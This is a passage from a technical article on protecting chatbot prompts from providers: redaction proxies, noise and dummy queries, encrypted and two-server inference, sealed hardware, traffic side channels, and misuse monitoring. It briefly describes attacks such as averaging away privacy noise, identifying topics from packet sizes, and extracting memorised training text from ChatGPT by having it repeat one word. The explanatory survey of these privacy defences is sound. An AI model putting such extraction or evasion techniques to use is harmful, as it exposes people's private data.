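The measure counts a few shared letters as a leak even if the rewritten text no longer identifies anyone, and it misses a paraphrase that still identifies the person. Agyemang and colleagues also do not report the quality of the answers. PAPILLON's results suggest that the loss of quality could be large with such a small model, because a version built on a local model with 3 billion weights scored 60.9%, even though it also used GPT-4o-mini.

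### Agents

Asking the user to review each prompt works only if the user writes it. A coding agent chooses which files to read and may send many requests during one task. LLM-Redactor can run as a proxy, a program on the same computer that the agent's requests pass through on their way to the provider. It replaces each detail it finds with a numbered label and restores the originals in the response. It keeps the list matching labels to details only in memory, so a crash erases the list instead of leaving it on disk. In a strict mode, it blocks a request when it can't determine whether something is sensitive.

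Code is still one of the hardest cases, because function names, database layouts and project codenames may be confidential, and the provider's model often needs them to do the work. Even with all three methods, 31.3% of these details leaked. A proxy also checks only the traffic that passes through it. Grok Build copied whole repositories to company storage, and a filter on the agent's requests to the model would not have caught files that travelled by another route. Giving the agent access to only the folder it needs would limit both kinds of leak without relying on software to recognise secrets.

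### Recovering what noise hides

To avoid storing sensitive data, Preempt keeps no record of earlier sessions, and its ε applies to each session separately. It therefore adds fresh noise to a user's age in each session, and a provider that collects these noisy ages can average them to reduce the noise. With ε = 1, the rounded average of ten noisy ages equals the true age about 43% of the time, and the average of fifty about 79%. Reusing the same noisy age would prevent this, but Preempt would then have to store it.

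A provider can use related numbers in a single message to reduce the noise that hides them. If a user mentions both a monthly and an annual salary and the software adds noise to each separately, the provider can divide the annual figure by twelve, which also divides its noise by twelve. The user can prevent this by telling Preempt how the two figures are related. The provider can also read a number directly from the user's words if, for example, the software alters "50" but doesn't recognise "my fiftieth birthday" as an age.

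More fundamentally, random word replacement leaves most words unchanged at settings that keep text readable. LLM-Redactor replaces each eligible word with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 1.8% at ε = 4, so an attacker who assumes that nothing has changed is correct for about 98% of those words. Local differential privacy over a vocabulary of 50,000 words would let at most about 0.1% of words survive at the same ε. The stated ε of 4 is valid only if each word has a single possible substitute, so the privacy guarantee is much weaker than it seems. Adding this noise to redaction raised the leak rate from 15.3% to 17.6% for names and contact details and lowered it from 58.5% to 51.7% for code. Agyemang and colleagues note that the noise can't be relied on to replace the words that redaction missed.

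### Hiding a question in a crowd

*Ask in the Crowd* proposes that the user's software hide the question among dummy questions instead of altering it. Together, the questions form a group whose members look alike, which k-anonymity requires and a single prompt lacks.

The dummy topics must keep hiding the real one over repeated use. Suppose the software picks nine dummy topics at random from a list of a hundred each week, and the user asks about epilepsy every week. In the first week, the provider sees ten equally likely topics. By the third week, there is about a 93% chance that epilepsy is the only topic to have appeared every time. The software can avoid this by keeping the same nine dummy topics, with believable follow-up questions for each, for as long as the user has the account. The user must trust the software to invent convincing dummies, but needs no promise from the provider or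 anyone else. Someone has to pay for ten answers instead of one.

A user's question can also be hidden among other people's questions. A relay, a server between the users and the provider, can collect questions from many users and pass them on without names or account details. Unlike dummies, a relay hides who asked a question rather than which question a person asked. The model needs to answer each question only once, but the relay doesn't help if details in the question identify the sender, so the software would have to find and remove those details first.

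A relay also shifts trust from the provider to the relay's operator. An operator who can read the questions learns everything the provider would have learned, plus the senders' names. Users can prevent this by encrypting each question so that only the provider can read it. They then have to trust the operator and the provider not to compare records, since together they could match each question to its sender. They also depend on the other users being real. A provider that supplied 49 of the 50 questions in a batch would know who sent the last one, by the same reasoning as in the attack on Clio with planted chats. An honest-but-curious provider would not do this, but an outsider who wanted to expose a particular user might.

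## Tests of hiding the prompt from the provider

Software on the user's device can make the age in the Leeds message less exact, but the mention of epilepsy has to stay because the advice depends on it. Other methods let a model work on the whole message while keeping it from the provider. The provider can compute on text that stays encrypted or split between servers, or it can run the model in hardware that keeps the text hidden from its staff. The user can also run a model at home and send the provider nothing.

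### Computing on text that nobody can read

A language model turns a prompt into numbers, then mostly multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results. Suppose two of the private numbers are 34 and 12, their weights are 3 and 2, and the model must calculate 3 × 34 + 2 × 12 = 126. The user adds a secret random number to each private number, say 400 and 700, and sends 434 and 712. The server calculates 3 × 434 + 2 × 712 = 2,726. The user knows that the secret numbers contributed 3 × 400 + 2 × 700 = 2,600, and subtracts this to get 126. If both sides keep only the last three digits throughout, and the user draws the secret numbers at random from 0 to 999, then 434 could equally well hide any number from 0 to 999.

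Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on hidden numbers in a similar way. The toy version saves no work, because the user has to know the weights and repeat the sum on the secret numbers. In real schemes, the user decrypts the result with one key, however long the calculation was. CKKS, the usual scheme for language models, offers only addition and multiplication, so engineers approximate exponentials and divisions with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further multiplications, and the server has to restore that capacity with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

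Secure multi-party computation splits each number between servers. The user sends random-looking parts to servers A and B, and each server computes the same sum on its own parts, again keeping only three digits:

| | First number | Second number | 3 × first + 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's real numbers | 34 | 12 | 126 |
| Server A's parts | 710 | 455 | 40 |
| Server B's parts | 324 | 557 | 86 |

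The user adds 40 and 86 and gets 126. Server A can't work out 34 from 710, but anyone with both parts can add 710 and 324 and read 34 from the last digits. The user therefore has to trust the two operators not to pool their data.

A model also has to make comparisons, such as whether a number is above zero, and neither server can do this with only its own part of the number. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), the servers reveal to each other the hidden number plus a random mask, such as 34 + 500 = 534, and use keys prepared in advance to look up their parts of the answer for 534. Each mask can be used only once, because if the servers also saw 12 + 500 = 512, they would know that the two hidden numbers differ by 22. Every calculation therefore needs fresh keys, and the design assumes a dealer who makes them. The dealer knows the masks, so the user has to trust the dealer too.

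### How long encrypted answers take

In 2025 Roy Chowdhury and colleagues wrote that the best cryptographic methods took over 16 minutes for a single inference on BERT, a small 2018 model that analyses text but doesn't write it. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported 4.94 seconds with homomorphic encryption on eight H100 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs).

Researchers have also moved on to models that write. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, published software that runs an open model with 8 billion weights on encrypted prompts. The table gives times for Llama models of that size to process one short prompt:

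| System | Method | Prompt | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | 128 tokens | One H100 | 95 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 seconds |
| Ma and colleagues | Two servers | 64 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 per server | 10.6 seconds |

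These times cover only reading the prompt, up to the point where the model can pick its first token. If each further token took 21.6 seconds, a 200-token answer would take 72 minutes, although reusing earlier work could shorten this. The two-server time excludes the 6.6 seconds it took to generate 160 gigabytes of single-use keys. Distance between the servers also adds time, and servers run by independent companies would probably be in different buildings. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT and projected 9.9 seconds over a long-distance network.

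*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems published up to July 2026. The largest model that any of them ran with conventional full protection had 13 billion weights. That record dates from 2024, while public models have passed a trillion weights. The paper also uses published results to project how long one pass through a model with 70 billion weights would take. A two-server system would take about 115 seconds and use up 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would take another 20 minutes to move over a fast local network. A system using homomorphic encryption would take about four hours for a single user's request.

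The four-hour figure is out of date. It is scaled up from an older system that needed about 28 minutes for a smaller model, and scaling up the 21.6 seconds reported by You and colleagues in the same way gives roughly three minutes. Without encryption, a 70-billion-weight model produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so encryption would still be thousands of times slower. It is also unsafe to rank the systems by their headline times. Das and colleagues checked 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair with models, trust assumptions and accounting similar enough to compare directly.

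With homomorphic encryption, the user relies on mathematics to keep the prompt secret and on the provider only for a correct answer. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to check on hosted models, says cryptographic methods give the strongest guarantees of those it covers, but that the provider has to run the protocol. A ChatGPT user can delete details from a prompt today, but can't make OpenAI compute on encrypted text.

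### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing decrypts the prompt only inside a processor that encrypts the memory holding it, so an administrator who copies that memory can't read the prompt. The user's device verifies that it has reached such a machine through a check called remote attestation. The chip signs a report of the exact software it has started, and the device compares this report with a public list of approved software. The device encrypts the prompt only for a machine that matches. If an engineer adds code that logs prompts, the report changes and devices refuse to send anything, unless the company adds the new version to the list. Outsiders therefore need to be able to inspect every version on the list.

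According to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), sealed hardware slows a model by less than 7%, while secure multi-party computation took about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Sealing only the main processor and using no GPU is much slower. *SpliTEE* (2026) measured almost 83 seconds for 800 tokens with small models of 3 to 4 billion weights. Its own design cut this to 36 seconds by passing part of the work to an unsealed GPU. To protect the prompt, the design adds noise under differential privacy to the numbers that leave the sealed part.

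Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-documented system for consumers. Apple requires that only the user can see a request, which excludes even its own staff during processing, and that the system keeps nothing after the reply, even in debugging logs. This closes off the usual ways that stored chats have reached reviewers, thieves and courts. Engineers get no special access to running machines, and nobody should be able to single out one user's requests. Apple built the first version for its own data centres. According to Apple, the version it announced in June 2026 for Google's cloud relies on NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip, so some users now depend on hardware from three more companies.

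Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, follows a similar plan for Pixel phones. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that Google encrypts memory, isolates each user's data and gives staff no command-line access to the machines that run the model. It also reports that relays run by other companies hide the user's internet address, and that anonymous tokens prove a device may use the service without revealing whose it is. Meta's Private Processing uses sealed hardware for AI features in WhatsApp.

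Users can't inspect a data centre, so they depend on others who have examined parts of these systems. Google hired the security firm NCC Group, whose *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the overall design followed by detailed work on selected components. The firm found that an attacker could sometimes use timing to identify users behind the relay. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes the timing signal noisy, but this defence is weaker when few people are using the service. NCC Group considered its coverage reasonable overall but recorded gaps in its coverage of several components, including the attestation between the front-end servers and the model. The attestation gap matters because the user's assurance depends on attestation.

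Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), audited by Ernst & Young, covers a year of controls over how the company sets up the machines in its system. Because the report is about company procedures, it can't rule out a flaw in the software or the chip. Independent researchers Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the phone's side in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They worked out how the phone talks to Apple's servers, opened interfaces that Apple keeps closed, and used them to send their own queries and test the model. Apple says that anyone can check its promises, and this work shows that outsiders can check at least part of the system without Apple's help.

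The hardware is a weaker point. InfoQ (2025) quoted a commenter who objected to Google's design because researchers have published attacks on this kind of hardware, and because the chip maker holds the keys and might share them, willingly or under compulsion. The published attacks matter more here than they would on a home computer, because the sealed machine sits in the building of the company it is meant to keep out. That company, or an intruder with access to the building, has the time and tools to tamper with it. If someone extracted the key that signs attestation reports, an ordinary server could pass as a sealed one until device makers stopped trusting that key.

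Sealed hardware requires the user to trust the chip makers and the people who check the software, whereas encryption protects the prompt mathematically. For the person in Leeds, sealed hardware is still a large improvement over an ordinary chatbot, which requires trusting everyone with access to the provider's servers.

### Running the model on a phone or laptop

Users who run a model on their own device don't have to rely on a provider's promises. They still have to trust the app, but they can test it by turning off the internet connection and seeing whether it still answers. The model has to be smaller, mainly because the device has limited memory.

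Developers usually compress the weights of local models to about 4 bits each, so a billion weights take half a gigabyte. In the simplest designs, the device also reads every weight from memory for each new token, which caps the speed. The table assumes a good phone that reads 60 gigabytes a second and a good laptop that reads 150:

| Weights | Memory for the weights | Highest speed on the phone | Highest speed on the laptop |
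|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 40 tokens a second | 100 tokens a second |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 15 tokens a second | 38 tokens a second |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | Too large | 10 tokens a second |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | Too large | 4 tokens a second, with 64 GB of memory |

A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory can comfortably run a model of 3 to 8 billion weights at reading speed, about five tokens a second, and a well-equipped laptop can run one of about 30 billion. Some newer models run faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but all their weights still have to fit in memory.

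Quality is harder to judge. In the earlier tests with WildChat messages, an 8-billion-weight model running alone did only slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. Those models date from 2024, and both small and hosted models have probably improved since. Phone makers' choices suggest that a gap remains. Apple (2026) says Private Cloud Compute is meant for work too complex for models on the device. Google's *Private AI Compute* explains that Google moved some Pixel features to its sealed servers, including summaries of recordings in more languages.

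A local model can probably answer the question from Leeds adequately, because general advice on living with epilepsy is common in training data. It would be a poorer choice for checking a long medical history for drug interactions, and a person who isn't a doctor may not notice its mistakes.

### What still leaks

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or timing. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as it writes, and the size of each encrypted piece reveals the length of the text inside. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi, can record the sequence of sizes.

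In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much such an observer could learn. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times to chatbots based on 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to recognise the money-laundering question from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested the programs on wordings left out of training. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 98% on a scale where 100% means perfect separation. An observer could presumably do the same with questions about epilepsy.

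They also estimated how the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they report that it could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. But the published percentages suggest that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among these would be a rate of about four in 10,000, and at that rate roughly 95% of the flagged conversations would not be about money laundering. The leak is real, but the figures don't show that an observer could search a whole country's traffic for a rare topic.

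After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random-length filler to each piece of an answer. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this cut the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers think the filler probably makes the current attack impractical, though a better attack could change this. Sending tokens in groups of five worked well for most models but barely helped with GPT-4o mini. Decoy packets gave moderate protection and doubled or tripled the traffic.

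For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. Using the encrypted traffic, a program identified the model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and the type of request 76.7% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The types were broad, such as summaries or computer code, and only ten prompts represented each one. The models ran on the researchers' own server, without the defences that commercial services have added. Pouryousef and colleagues describe *NetEcho* (2025) as reconstructing both prompts and answers from such traffic.

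Sealed hardware doesn't stop this kind of leak, because the answer still has to travel to the user. With homomorphic encryption, the server does the same calculations for any two prompts of equal length, so timing should reveal little beyond the length. Fan and colleagues treat the prompt's length and the running time as public. Das and colleagues add the number of tokens and the volume of data exchanged, and find that systems are inconsistent about protecting such details.

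The provider also knows who its customers are. An ordinary subscription ties each request to an account and a payment card, even if the provider can't read the request. Signing up for an encrypted epilepsy service also reveals a good deal about a person. Relays and anonymous tokens can separate the account from the request, as Google's design does. A local model avoids both leaks unless it searches the web, which sends out some of the question, or the phone copies its chat history to an online backup.

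### Misuse that the provider can't see

A provider that can't read prompts can't notice that a customer is planning a cyberattack. Ma and colleagues raise this problem with their system and suggest checking who may use the service, limiting how many requests each user can make, and auditing answers at points where the service deliberately reveals them. The first two measures slow an attacker but don't show what the attacker is doing. The third gives up some privacy because an answer usually reveals the question, as when a reply begins "After an epilepsy diagnosis".

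Sealed hardware allows a better compromise. The provider can run its misuse detector next to the model and release only the verdict, much as OpenAI's system for business customers does. Even a verdict can be sensitive, since a question about how many epilepsy tablets are dangerous might trigger a self-harm warning. Mireshghallah and Li also criticise the criteria of providers' current detectors as opaque. Attestation could help by showing which detector is running, which would let outsiders test it but would also let attackers practise against it.

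A detector that doesn't store requests can't connect them, and Anthropic said it stores prompts to its most capable models because it needs to make those connections. Apple's rules forbid both storing requests and linking them to a user, so a system that follows them can't do this kind of monitoring. With homomorphic encryption, the provider can't read the detector's result for even one request, because the result stays encrypted under the key of the user being checked.

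Open models weaken the objection that hiding prompts from the provider prevents monitoring for misuse, because anyone can already run one at home unmonitored. Hiding prompts adds danger only to the extent that the hosted model can do harmful things that downloadable models can't. Running a moderately capable model in sealed hardware to answer questions about health, money or family reduces safety very little. The objection is serious for the strongest models, and designs that let business customers hold their own logs have come closest to answering it.

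### Memorised training data

Hiding prompts from the provider doesn't protect people whose information is in the training data. Encrypted computation is meant to produce the same answer as ordinary computation, so the model can reveal a memorised phone number just as easily. Running a model locally makes extraction easier, because the owner has the weights and can try as many prompts as the device allows. A hosted service that can't read prompts can't detect someone sending thousands of them to extract training text, as researchers did by telling ChatGPT to repeat one word.

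To protect both groups, a developer would have to train the model with differential privacy and then run it where the provider can't read the prompts. If this sealed service also keeps no prompts, its provider can't train the next model on them, so the message from Leeds can't turn up in a stranger's answer.
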